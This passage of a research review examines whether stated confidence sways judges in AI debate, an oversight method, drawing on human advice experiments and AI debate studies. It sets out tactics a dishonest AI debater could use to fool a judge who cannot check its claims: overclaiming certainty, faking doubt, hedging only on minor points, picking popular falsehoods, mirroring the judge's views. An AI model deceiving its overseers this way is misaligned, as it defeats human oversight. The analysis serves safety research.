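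The member with strong evidence was more confident, at 70 on a 100-point scale against 57, and won the partner over on 61% of trials. The member with weak evidence won on 32%, and the two disagreed on the remaining 7%. Discussion greatly improved the less informed members' accuracy. In a pilot study, people who saw the weak likenesses and had no partner picked the right face 7% of the time, which was below chance. After discussion, less informed members picked it 60% of the time. The better informed members' accuracy fell from 73% to 66% because their partners sometimes talked them out of the right answer.

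Recordings of the conversations show people telling each other how confident they were. In one, a participant put their certainty at 75 to 80, and the partner said this was far higher than their own and accepted the answer. But many pairs spent their time comparing ears, hairstyles and earrings, so they exchanged reasons as well as confidence levels.

Pulford and colleagues then used a task that gave people less to discuss. In Experiment 2, 82 students worked in pairs to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One member of the pair had strong evidence, a target that clearly matched one shape, while the other had a target midway between the two. The better-informed member prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. In Experiment 3, 78 students did the same task, half of them face to face and half by instant message from separate rooms. The better-informed member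 prevailed on 85% of trials overall, with no reliable difference between the face-to-face and messaging groups.

Pulford and colleagues had expected the effect to be weaker in typed messages, which remove facial expression, gesture and tone of voice, but it persisted. Judges in AI debate usually read a transcript, and reading instead of listening does not by itself protect them from the confidence heuristic.

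The typed conversations show that people can convey confidence without giving a number. They were very short, and partners usually did not discuss how sure they were. Instead, the partner with strong evidence named an answer first on 73% of trials across both channels. People who named an answer first more often were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak (both correlations were about 0.4). Speaking first without proposing an answer did not help, and was often a sign of doubt, as when someone opened by asking what the partner thought. Fixed turns or simultaneous opening statements in a debate remove the cue of who speaks first, but debaters can still show confidence in their wording.

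These effects are very large, but they don't show how much confidence matters by itself. Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence, which in turn affected confidence, so the more confident member also had a better answer and could sometimes explain why. The partner with weak evidence had little reason to resist, since with two shapes and an uninformative target, their own view was a 50/50 guess, and insisting on it risked the payment for agreement. Sah's experiments varied the advisor's confidence independently of everything else, so they are better evidence that confidence itself persuades. The Pulford experiments are stronger evidence that people rely on confidence in live conversation, and that this usually serves them well when their partner shares their goals.

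In Experiment 1, the better-informed partner was noticeably less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence between partners before they talked was below about 25 points. Pulford and colleagues treat this only as a possible trend to investigate. If a similar threshold held in debate, the 29-point gap in the storeroom case would be only slightly above it. But smaller gaps in Experiment 1 also went with weaker evidence, which could explain the result without any threshold.

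### When the speaker gains by misleading

Seven years later, the same laboratory tested pairs in which one partner could gain by misleading the other. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) gave 110 undergraduates, in 55 pairs, the same kind of shape task with new rewards, paid to two participants picked by lottery. If both partners chose the right shape, each stood to earn £30, and if both chose the wrong one, £20. If only one was right, that participant stood to earn £60 and the other got nothing, or £10 in some trials. A well-informed partner therefore did best by steering the other to the wrong answer and privately writing down the right one. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether any answer was correct.

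Most informed participants did not lie, although they had a reason to. They wrote down the right answer on 97% of trials, and their last spoken answer was right on 91%, a difference Pulford and colleagues attribute to deception. Uninformed participants wrote down the right answer on 74% of trials, compared with about 53% for people who judged such shapes alone in the pilot for the 2018 experiments. Listening to a partner with a reason to lie therefore still seems to have helped a good deal.

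Informed participants often faked doubt, withholding the right answer at the start of the discussion on 31% of trials. They usually shared it later, and both partners ended up right on 21% of all trials after such a start. But on 8% of all trials, the informed partner withheld the answer, the other chose wrongly, and the informed one took the top reward. Naming an answer first is a sign of confidence, so staying quiet makes a knowledgeable person look ignorant. A judge that learned only to distrust bold claims would miss this tactic.

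The results suggest that human listeners can still use a speaker's confidence as a guide, even among rivals, because many people, unlike a debater trained only to win, tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. The setting was also less adversarial than a debate, since both participants preferred a shared right answer to a shared wrong one, and the listener had some evidence of their own, however poor.

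Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) studied a more competitive setting. Participants took an IQ test, told each other how well they thought they had scored, and then chose whether to enter two-player tournaments in which the higher score won. They were likely to enter when they had stated more confidence than their rival, and very unlikely to enter when they had stated less. So the rival's unverified statement influenced them, even though the rival had an obvious reason to bluff.

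The speakers exploited this. Men overstated their confidence when it was better to scare a rival off, and both men and women understated it when it was better to lure a rival in. Charness and colleagues found this behavior consistent with the game's equilibrium, and it is what one would expect from the theory of cheap talk.

Some speakers come to believe their own claims when they try to persuade others. In *Strategically delusional* (2019), Soldà, Ke and colleagues ran experiments online and then in a laboratory, in which participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and only then estimated their own score. The other half gave the estimate first. Both groups had similar scores, but those who started with the essay rated their own performance higher, even though the experimenters paid for accurate estimates.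 When they could choose which of their answers to check, they also tended to choose in a way that gave them good news.

Five reviewers who had not taken the test read each essay and guessed the writer's score, and more confident writers convinced them more. Soldà and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Schwardman and van der Weele that found the same pattern in face-to-face interviews. The experimenters gave people noisy hints about their results, which shifted their confidence at random, and those whom the hints made surer were more persuasive. Because the shifts were random, it is hard to argue that confident people simply had better stories.

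Under the definitions used here, these writers were badly calibrated, but to the extent that they believed their own estimates, they were not overclaiming. A judge looking for signs of lying would find few. Habit may also matter. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, found that advisors use confidence to promote themselves even when listeners punish it.

None of these experiments reproduces the whole storeroom case, in which two speakers defend opposite answers with different levels of confidence to a third person who never learns the truth. Sah's participants heard only one speaker, Price and Stone's heard two who agreed, and in the competitive experiments the listener was usually a player in the game. Together, the experiments suggest that a human judge would lean toward the debater who claims 99%, but they don't measure how far the judge would lean once an opponent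 objects.

### What people do when nobody states any confidence

A judge who cannot check claims may also rely on an opinion it held before the debate. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of prior opinions in *'Identify the Expert'* by removing every other cue, including any display of confidence. They recruited 600 people to represent the population of England and Wales by age and sex, so their experiment relied less on students than the others described here.

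Participants answered ten two-option economics questions and saw the recommendations of two computerised advisors. The expert always gave the answer that most academic economists accept. The other advisor, whom Alysandratos and colleagues call the populist, always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of the public, which was right on four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisors worked, but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 if they picked the expert and £1.05 if they picked the populist.

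Only 32.5% chose the expert, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Among those whose answers matched one advisor's more often than the other's, about 85% chose that advisor. This is a poor strategy for people who know little economics, because the populist was designed to agree with them.

A second group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which is enough to identify the expert by counting agreements. Someone with three correct answers must agree with the expert on exactly three questions, so if one advisor agrees with them on three and the other on seven, the first is the expert. The share choosing the expert rose to 42%, still below half. To take pride out of the decision, a third group saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, and 34% chose the expert.

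The listeners' misplaced confidence explains part of the failure. On one question, average confidence was over 80% while fewer than 30% of participants answered correctly. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated what a perfectly logical person would have concluded in the first group, starting from each participant's stated confidence in their own answers. This ideal reasoner would have picked the expert in only 57 of 200 cases (28.5%), slightly worse than the real participants did, because careful reasoning can't make up for starting beliefs that are wrong and held too firmly.

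A judge that cannot check the claims in a debate may therefore go with the answer it already favoured. The experiment does not test what happens when the judge agrees with one debater but the other sounds more confident. A dishonest debater who can choose which falsehood to defend would benefit from picking a popular one and sounding sure of it.

### Listeners who find certainty suspicious

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, a study covering financial advice, product performance and sports results, reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappears when there are signs that the situation allows high certainty. These people seem to judge advisors by how sure anyone could reasonably be. That is the right test in the storeroom case, because nobody could be 99% sure from a caretaker's habits.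 But it works only if the judge knows roughly how much certainty the evidence could support, and a judge who cannot follow the X-ray cannot tell whether a radiologist could justifiably be 99% sure.

The same study found that an advisor who makes several forecasts can look more expert by lowering its average confidence and varying it more between forecasts. An honest debater's confidence will naturally vary if it is sure of some points and doubtful about others, but a dishonest debater can imitate this, for example by expressing doubt on minor points while claiming near certainty on the one that decides the verdict.

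It is not clear what sort of judge would resist the surer speaker. Price and Stone found that students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, were if anything more inclined to prefer the overconfident advisor. The two findings may be compatible, since enjoying thought is different from stopping to question a first impression, but they are a reason not to assume that clever or diligent judges will be immune. In Pulford's first two experiments, no personality measure, including need for cognition and assertiveness, reliably predicted who persuaded whom.

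## When does hedging cost a speaker credibility, and when does overclaiming?

Listeners who cannot check claims tend to believe the more confident speaker, but they can turn against that speaker if they catch a mistake. The calibration hypothesis explains both reactions. It proposes that listeners assume a speaker's confidence matches what the speaker knows until they get evidence about that match, and then rely on the evidence instead. If this is right, how much credibility a speaker loses by hedging or overclaiming depends on what listeners can find out about the speaker.

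### Witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie tested the hypothesis on college students in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007).

In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a theft on a campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, claiming that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. A prosecution witness who admitted doubt and made the error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as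 a sure witness who made no error.

With only about a dozen students per version, the first experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The second had 103 participants and looked more like a debate. Two witnesses, one confident and one not, gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. Since both witnesses had made a mistake, the mistake alone cannot explain the change. It also had no direct bearing on how the accident happened.

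A short calculation shows that this reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a sure witness makes claims with 95% confidence and a hesitant witness makes them with 65% confidence. The listener thinks each is equally likely to be calibrated, and so right as often as its stated confidence implies, or careless, and right half the time whatever it claims. At first, the listener should give the sure witness's claims a 72.5% chance of being true and the hesitant witness's claims a 57.5% chance. Then each witness gets one claim wrong. A calibrated witness makes that mistake 5% of the time at 95% confidence, against 50% for a careless witness, so the chance that the sure witness is calibrated falls from 50% to 9%. For the hesitant witness, the comparison is 35% against 50%, and the chance falls only to 41%. The listener should now trust the hesitant witness's next claim slightly more, giving it a 56%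 chance of being true against 54% for the sure witness's.

In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Participants favoured the well-calibrated witness. The researchers describe calibration as whether a witness's beliefs were justified. By that standard, a debater who says 70% when the evidence supports 70% deserves credit even if its answer turns out to be wrong.

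Judging speakers by how well their confidence matches their accuracy takes effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a study of how preschoolers choose whom to trust, describes an earlier experiment with adults and with five- and six-year-olds. Each of two witnesses was right once and wrong once. One sounded confident both times, and the other sounded confident only when right. Both then confidently gave further facts, and participants said whom they believed. Adults believed the witness who had sounded confident only when right. The children believed the one who had always sounded confident, and so did adults who were occupied with another mental task. A person judging a long technical debate may be under a similar mental load.

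### Confidence as a promise

An exposed error may also damage a speaker's credibility because it breaks a promise. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017) that speakers who express confidence accept a penalty if their message proves unreliable. This gives listeners a reason to believe confident messages, provided that they do impose the penalty.

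In three of Vullioud and colleagues' four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident sender. Once the advice proved misguided, they trusted the unconfident sender more. Senders whose advice failed also lost more trust if participants had followed them because they were confident rather than because they were competent. This fits the idea that confidence works as a promise.

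This loss of trust cannot deter the liar in the storeroom case because it depends on the truth coming out. It also deters a speaker only if it carries over to later encounters. When both debaters are copies of one AI system, the liar in one debate may be the honest side in the next, and a judge that trusted the system less would lower its trust in both sides equally.

In *Verbal Versus Nonverbal Overconfidence*, Tenney and colleagues propose that how much overconfidence hurts a speaker's reputation depends on whether the speaker expresses it in words or through their manner. A judge who reads a transcript sees only the words. In principle, that should make it easier to hold overconfidence against a debater, who can hardly deny having written "99%".

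Speakers may keep overclaiming even when listeners punish them for it. Van Zant ran four experiments and a survey of advice professionals to compare two explanations of overconfident advice: advisors have learned that listeners reward confidence, or they overclaim out of habit whenever they want to look competent. If the first is right, advisors should tone down their confidence when listeners punish it. In the first experiment, advisors made repeated decisions and received noisy feedback showing that the penalty for overconfidence exceeded the reward for calibrated confidence. They were still more overconfident than people who made their judgements in private.

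Van Zant's results favour habit as the explanation for overclaiming. Advisors stated more confidence than they privately held when they knew that others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Both conditions are always present in a debate. He found that neither self-deception nor a sincere wish to help drove the overconfidence, whereas the essay writers had talked themselves into believing their own claims. A trained AI system need not share the human habit, though, and might respond more readily to a penalty that affected its verdicts.

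### Uncertain advice and uncertain advisors

The witness experiments suggest that hedging protects the credibility of a speaker who makes a mistake, but it might still reduce credibility when no mistake comes to light. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, published in 2018 as *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. They distinguished an advisor who seems unsure from advice that describes an uncertain outcome. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned money for correct predictions. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets.

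The table compares several wordings with a flat prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win the game". Its sources are Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
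|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance" that the Cubs will win | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance" | Better |
| "I am X% confident that" they will win | The same |
| The Cubs "are more likely to win" | No worse |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am not sure, but I think" they will win | Worse |

Ranges, such as a forecast of 197 to 217 total points, also did no harm. Participants were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when making their own predictions.

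Numbers therefore fared better than vague words overall, but not every vague phrase lowered the ratings. "Probably" did, while "more likely", which is just as vague, did not. The ratings may depend more on whether the doubt seems to be about the world or about the advisor. A 57% chance describes the game, and someone who knows a great deal about baseball could still give that number. "I am not sure" suggests that a better-informed advisor might have been sure. This explanation is uncertain, because "I am X% confident" also describes the advisor and did no harm. In one study, an advisor could gain by opening with "I am very confident that", so an honest debater might do well to say firmly that the evidence supports 70%, without apologising for it.

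In the last two studies, participants chose between an advisor who gave flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances. More than 80% preferred the one who gave chances, whichever of the two came second. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that a speaker doesn't need false certainty, but these studies compared a probability with complete certainty about a game that nobody could be certain of. The dishonest debater in the storeroom says 99%, not 100%, so it is also giving a probability. The laboratory study also found that the preference for uncertain advice grew with the size of the probability, which would favour the 99%.

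Gaertig and Simmons later measured whether people act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 participants forecast sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's survey answers. Participants made their own estimate, then saw one from a statistical model or a human advisor. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. For example, one football forecast gave 45 total points as the best prediction, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

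The interval made advice slightly more persuasive. In the sports studies, participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's estimate over their own. The effect was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was often too small to be statistically reliable in a single study. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval may sound more credible and also lets people see whether their own guess falls outside the reasonable range.

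In one study, some participants received good forecasts and others received forecasts that the experimenters had distorted with random numbers. Including an interval made the forecasts more persuasive by about the same amount in both groups. A modest statement of uncertainty can therefore make even bad advice more persuasive. Both honest and dishonest debaters can hedge this way with little loss of credibility.

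Expressing doubt can even make an expert more persuasive, as Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) found in some cases. *Calibration*, an anonymous blog post, reports a similar finding from one study, whose author explained that doubt from an expert surprises people and makes them pay closer attention to the message. The post itself suggests that admitting possible error makes a speaker seem self-aware and open-minded. In a debate, closer attention helps an honest debater if the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one, but seeming self-aware helps any debater who can imitate it.

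Listeners also use an adviser's doubt to judge how sure they should be themselves. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports experiments in which people who saw clear information and then heard an adviser hesitantly agree with them often became less confident. This happened most consistently when they had been much surer than an expert adviser. An honest debater who states 70% confidence might similarly make an overconfident judge less sure. But in five other experiments, people paid limited attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty in the situation. A judge may therefore not notice that 99% is implausible for a question about a caretaker's habits.

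### Two advisers who disagree

None of this shows which speaker wins when two give opposite answers. Stanciu and Fiser (2022) came closer in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* by studying whether people correct for an adviser's known tendency to overclaim.

In their example, a student needs help with an equation. Two classmates, Anna and Emma, both scored 70% on the last mathematics test, though Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve the equation, and Emma says 70%. At face value, Anna is the better choice. If the student corrects for each classmate's past error, Anna's chance is about 60% and Emma's about 80%.

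Sixty people watched two fictitious players guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain alien. Each player marked its confidence on a slider, and participants then saw the right answer. Every 30 rounds, they also saw each player's total correct answers and average confidence. In the next phase, participants placed 60 bets on the alien's location without seeing the pictures, using only the two players' answers, which always conflicted, and the players' stated confidence. They received no feedback until the end.

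In the main comparisons, the two players were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident. The data did not support the prediction that participants would correct for this by siding with the calibrated player even when the overconfident one claimed to be up to about 15 points surer. Calibration still had some effect, since the more confident player had more influence only when it was also calibrated. But participants did not properly discount confidence based on the records they had seen, which were far more complete than those a debate judge is likely to have.

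Participants also based their own confidence on that of the adviser they sided with and ignored how sure the other one was. A judge who did the same in the storeroom case and sided with the 99% debater would feel almost certain that the door was open. If the judge averaged the two numbers instead, the honest debater's 70% would lower that confidence.

### Learning whom to trust without the answers

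A judge that never learns the correct answer might use its own opinions as a substitute. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge advisors by whether the advisors agree with them, and give more weight to cases in which they felt sure of their own answer. Someone who is certain of an answer therefore has more reason to distrust an advisor who disagrees than someone who is guessing does.

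Their first experiment had 46 participants, half of whom received feedback after each trial. Over 500 trials, participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, stated their confidence, heard an advisor and then gave a final answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. All four sounded sure equally often, so participants could not simply trust the most confident one.

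Across both groups, participants rated the accurate advisors and the calibrated advisors as more competent, and feedback made no reliable difference to these ratings. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn how accurate and calibrated advisors are without being shown the answers. In the group without feedback, the ratings followed the same pattern, but with only 23 participants the effects of accuracy and calibration were borderline (p = 0.07 and 0.05).

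The method depends heavily on how much the judge knows. Suppose there are two possible answers, the judge is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The table applies this formula to the experiment's two levels of advisor accuracy.

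| How often the judge is right | Agreement with an advisor who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an advisor who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |

A judge who is right 95% of the time sees almost the full difference between the advisors. One who is right 70% of the time, about the level in the dots experiment, sees a 20-point difference as 8 points. A judge who can only guess sees no difference, and one who is usually wrong, as people are about some popular misconceptions, agrees more often with the worse advisor. Weighting each case by the judge's confidence helps when the judge is surest about the questions they know best, but makes the comparison worse when the judge is confidently mistaken.

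Another problem arises when the judge and the advisor make the same errors. An advisor that always repeated the judge's opinion would appear perfect to the judge, even if both were right on only 70% of questions. Pescetelli and Yeung created such dependence in two further experiments and found that it distorted trust in predictable ways, which differed from the distortions with feedback. In their simulations of larger groups, the same way of learning could produce lasting clusters of people with similar biases.

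A judge that cannot check claims is usually about 50% confident in either answer to the disputed question (the 50% row of the table), so it learns nothing about a debater's reliability from whether the debater agrees with it. It could instead check the debaters' answers to other questions that it knows well, but a debater that can guess the judge's opinions could win trust by repeating them.

### Mistakes on side issues

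When the judge cannot check the main claim, its main remaining protection is catching a debater in an error on a side issue that it can check. This worked in the second witness experiment, where the exposed error had nothing to do with the accident. Suppose the dishonest debater in the storeroom case claims to be 99% sure the door was open, and also claims to be certain that the caretaker was on the late shift that week, but the staff rota shows an early shift. The judge still cannot check whether the door was open, but it has seen that this debater's certainty is unreliable. In a debate, unlike in most advice, an opponent has a motive to point out the error.

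It is disputed how far an error on one point should lower belief in the rest of what a speaker says. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people assess other people's memories, reports that even minor inconsistencies usually make mock jurors believe a witness less. Researchers now think that an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about the accuracy of the rest of the testimony. That finding concerns memory, and a witness can misremember a time but still be right about a face. It applies less to a debater suspected of overstating its certainty, since a false "I am certain" is direct evidence of overstatement. But an honest debater can also misread a document, so a judge that penalized every error would sometimes penalize the honest side.

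The honest debater can limit this risk by hedging on side issues as well. If it says the caretaker was probably on the late shift and is wrong, the witness experiments suggest that it will lose little credibility. The dishonest debater can also hedge on side issues, sounding sure only of the points it has right, and then make a confident false claim about the door. In the experiment with children, the adults believed the later confident claims of a witness with the same record of being sure only when right.

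## Does the surer side win actual AI debates?

The advice experiments suggest that a judge who cannot check claims will lean toward the surer debater, but in a debate an opponent can respond. A direct test would keep a debate's arguments and evidence the same and change only how sure each side says it is. The judge would not see the sources or the right answer during or after the debate.

For the storeroom question, four versions of one transcript would be enough.

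| Stated confidence in the true answer | Stated confidence in the false answer | What the verdicts would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | How judges treat an honest hedge against an overclaim |
| 99% | 70% | Whether the advantage follows the higher number to the other side |
| 70% | 70% | How persuasive the arguments are by themselves |
| 99% | 99% | Whether two overclaims leave the judge surer than two hedges |

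The first two versions matter most. If 41% of judges side with the true answer in the first and 59% in the second, stated confidence moves verdicts by about 9 points in either direction, regardless of the arguments' quality. An experiment would need about 130 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many.

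The test also needs many questions, including some on which the honest debater argues for the wrong answer. If the honest side were always right, siding with the more modest debater would look like a perfect rule. Fixed transcripts leave out the main thing a debate adds, the honest side's chance to object to the liar's claim of 99% confidence. A second experiment could add that one objection and measure how much it reduces the liar's advantage.

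Four experiments come close to testing this, but none varied how sure the debaters said they were, so their evidence is indirect.

### Style and verdicts in detective debates

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can gain votes through style while the underlying story stays the same. They had language models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had also suspected. In a story about a stolen necklace, one side accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels could have marked the bedroom carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

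In each debate, both sides first recounted the facts that suited them, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. Participants read the debate but could not check it against the story. They picked the side they thought was accusing the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a right answer. They were better protected than the storeroom judge because the instructions allowed the models to interpret facts but not to invent them.

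Each story had one plain debate and 16 others in which one side used one of four rhetorical tricks. The culprit's accuser used the trick in half of these and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half, which separates the effect of the trick from the effect of being right. In total, 369 people each judged one of the 68 debates.

| Trick | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater (points) | 95% confidence interval |
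|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early reason as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as drawing a broad conclusion from one incident | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an additional reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

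Together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a statistically reliable effect, because only about 75 people saw each one. The four estimates are too close together to rank.

The result is weaker evidence of irrational judging than it first appears. The verbose debater gave the judge an extra relevant reason, with supporting facts, so a judge who moved toward that side may have been responding to evidence. Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated debate only if the trick moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and moved none the other way, so the 8.6 points come from tricks that had already worked on a model. These tricks reasonably approximate what a debater would use after learning what wins, but the figure probably overstates the effect of an average rhetorical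 trick.

The tricks appear to have helped only the side that was behind. In the plain debates, 71% of participants sided with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a trick and 50% when the second speaker used one. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Liu and colleagues did not include confidence among the tricks and tried to hold it constant. They told the models not to let a trick change the certainty of what they said. A model also graded every debate for quality, and one criterion was a "clear, fluent, confident" delivery. Both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30, which made it harder for a debater who openly hedged to pass. Of the tricks, the fallacies come closest to overclaiming, since a debater who infers a man's character from one outburst claims more than the evidence supports. The fallacies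 had the smallest estimated effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to conclude that overclaiming would have less effect than the other tricks.

### Speaking first and feeling sure

Participants were right about 52% of the time, roughly what guessing would give, and they did no better in the plain debates. They did much better when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% right) than second (41%). The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%.

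Speaking first may not be the whole cause. Within each story, the same side always spoke first, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the stories may differ in difficulty. The six AI models that screened the debates sided with the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the plain debates, which is some evidence that the first speakers did not simply have better cases. A clean test would run each debate in both orders. The missing test of confidence would need to do the same, because an order effect this large could easily hide a smaller effect of stated confidence.

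Judges who felt surer of their verdicts were no more likely to be right. Participants rated their certainty on a seven-point scale, and the 107 who gave a 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. The odds that a judge had sided with the debater using a trick rose by 19% with each point of certainty, though this trend was barely significant. Keeping only the verdicts that judges felt sure of would not have improved the results.

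Noticing the manipulation did little to help participants judge correctly. After giving their verdicts, 55% of participants who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, as did 49% of those who had read a plain one. The 30% who correctly named the manipulating side were less likely to have sided with it (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate than the rest (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the manipulating side was telling the truth in half the debates.

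Attention to evidence looked more promising. Liu and colleagues sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each participant gave. Those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. Most of this advantage came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, mainly the heel marks, were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect people from the tricks, since 69% of those who did so sided with the debater using one. Physical evidence seems to help when a story contains a decisive object and the debate mentions it, but the storeroom case has no such object.

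### When the judge can see some real evidence

An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), shows how much better people judge when some of what they read is guaranteed to be true. The debaters were people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, who argued over hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

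Judges of these debates chose the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, where one expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and needed less quoted text.

The design pushed judges to be careful about their certainty. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said 99% lost almost nothing if right and 6.6 points if wrong. The researchers ranked judges by their average score. Judges also learned the right answer after every debate, unlike the storeroom judge, who never does. They were fairly well calibrated overall, but overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

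In 46% of the debates that the wrong side won, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their mind, so neither side could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. Better debaters could fix the first problem and more patient judges the second, but only because the story contained evidence that debaters could quote.

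When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued in the same experiment, debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers suspected that the model was not yet skilled enough at deceiving or refuting.

### People who changed their minds

By 2026 the debaters were much stronger, and people could learn from them without verified quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. They wrote simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other within a round. The study analysed the decisions of 507 people across all its experiments, and the researchers had told them not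 to look anything up.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false statement was that the United States funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. The dishonest debater said a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. Both sounded certain, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could not have used their tone to choose between them.

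Each participant picked a statement, rated their confidence, read the debate, and answered again. Among the 92 who answered about the same claim both times, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Nineteen of those who began wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, while four of those who began right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If people had been changing their answers at random, those who began wrong would not have switched so much more often than those who began right.

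A single AI consultant made people more confident but not more accurate. Of the 80 people who questioned one, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy barely changed (51% before and 49% after). Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it rose in the debate (58 to 68). Confident advisers had a similar effect in experiments without feedback. Adding an opponent seems to have limited the rise in confidence and paired it with a gain in accuracy.

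These groups are small, however, and the 58% after debate is not reliably above either the 50% expected from guessing or the 49% after consultancy. The clearest finding is the change within the debate group, which started unusually low. The debaters also always defended their assigned statements in full, so people judged two opposing cases rather than a hedge against an overclaim.

The judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the detective debates. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75 points of confidence. One explanation is that these claims were about the real world, so some people knew something relevant and felt surer when the debate fitted it. The detective stories were fictional, so the judge had only the debaters' words. If this explanation is right, a judge's confidence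 is least informative when it has no knowledge of its own.

### AI judges with and without beliefs of their own

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, mostly weaker than the debaters, and collected more than 75,000 decisions. Many of these models already had the facts, so their accuracy started well above chance. The table gives results for six models that judged without instructions about what to believe.

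| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | Reliable change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
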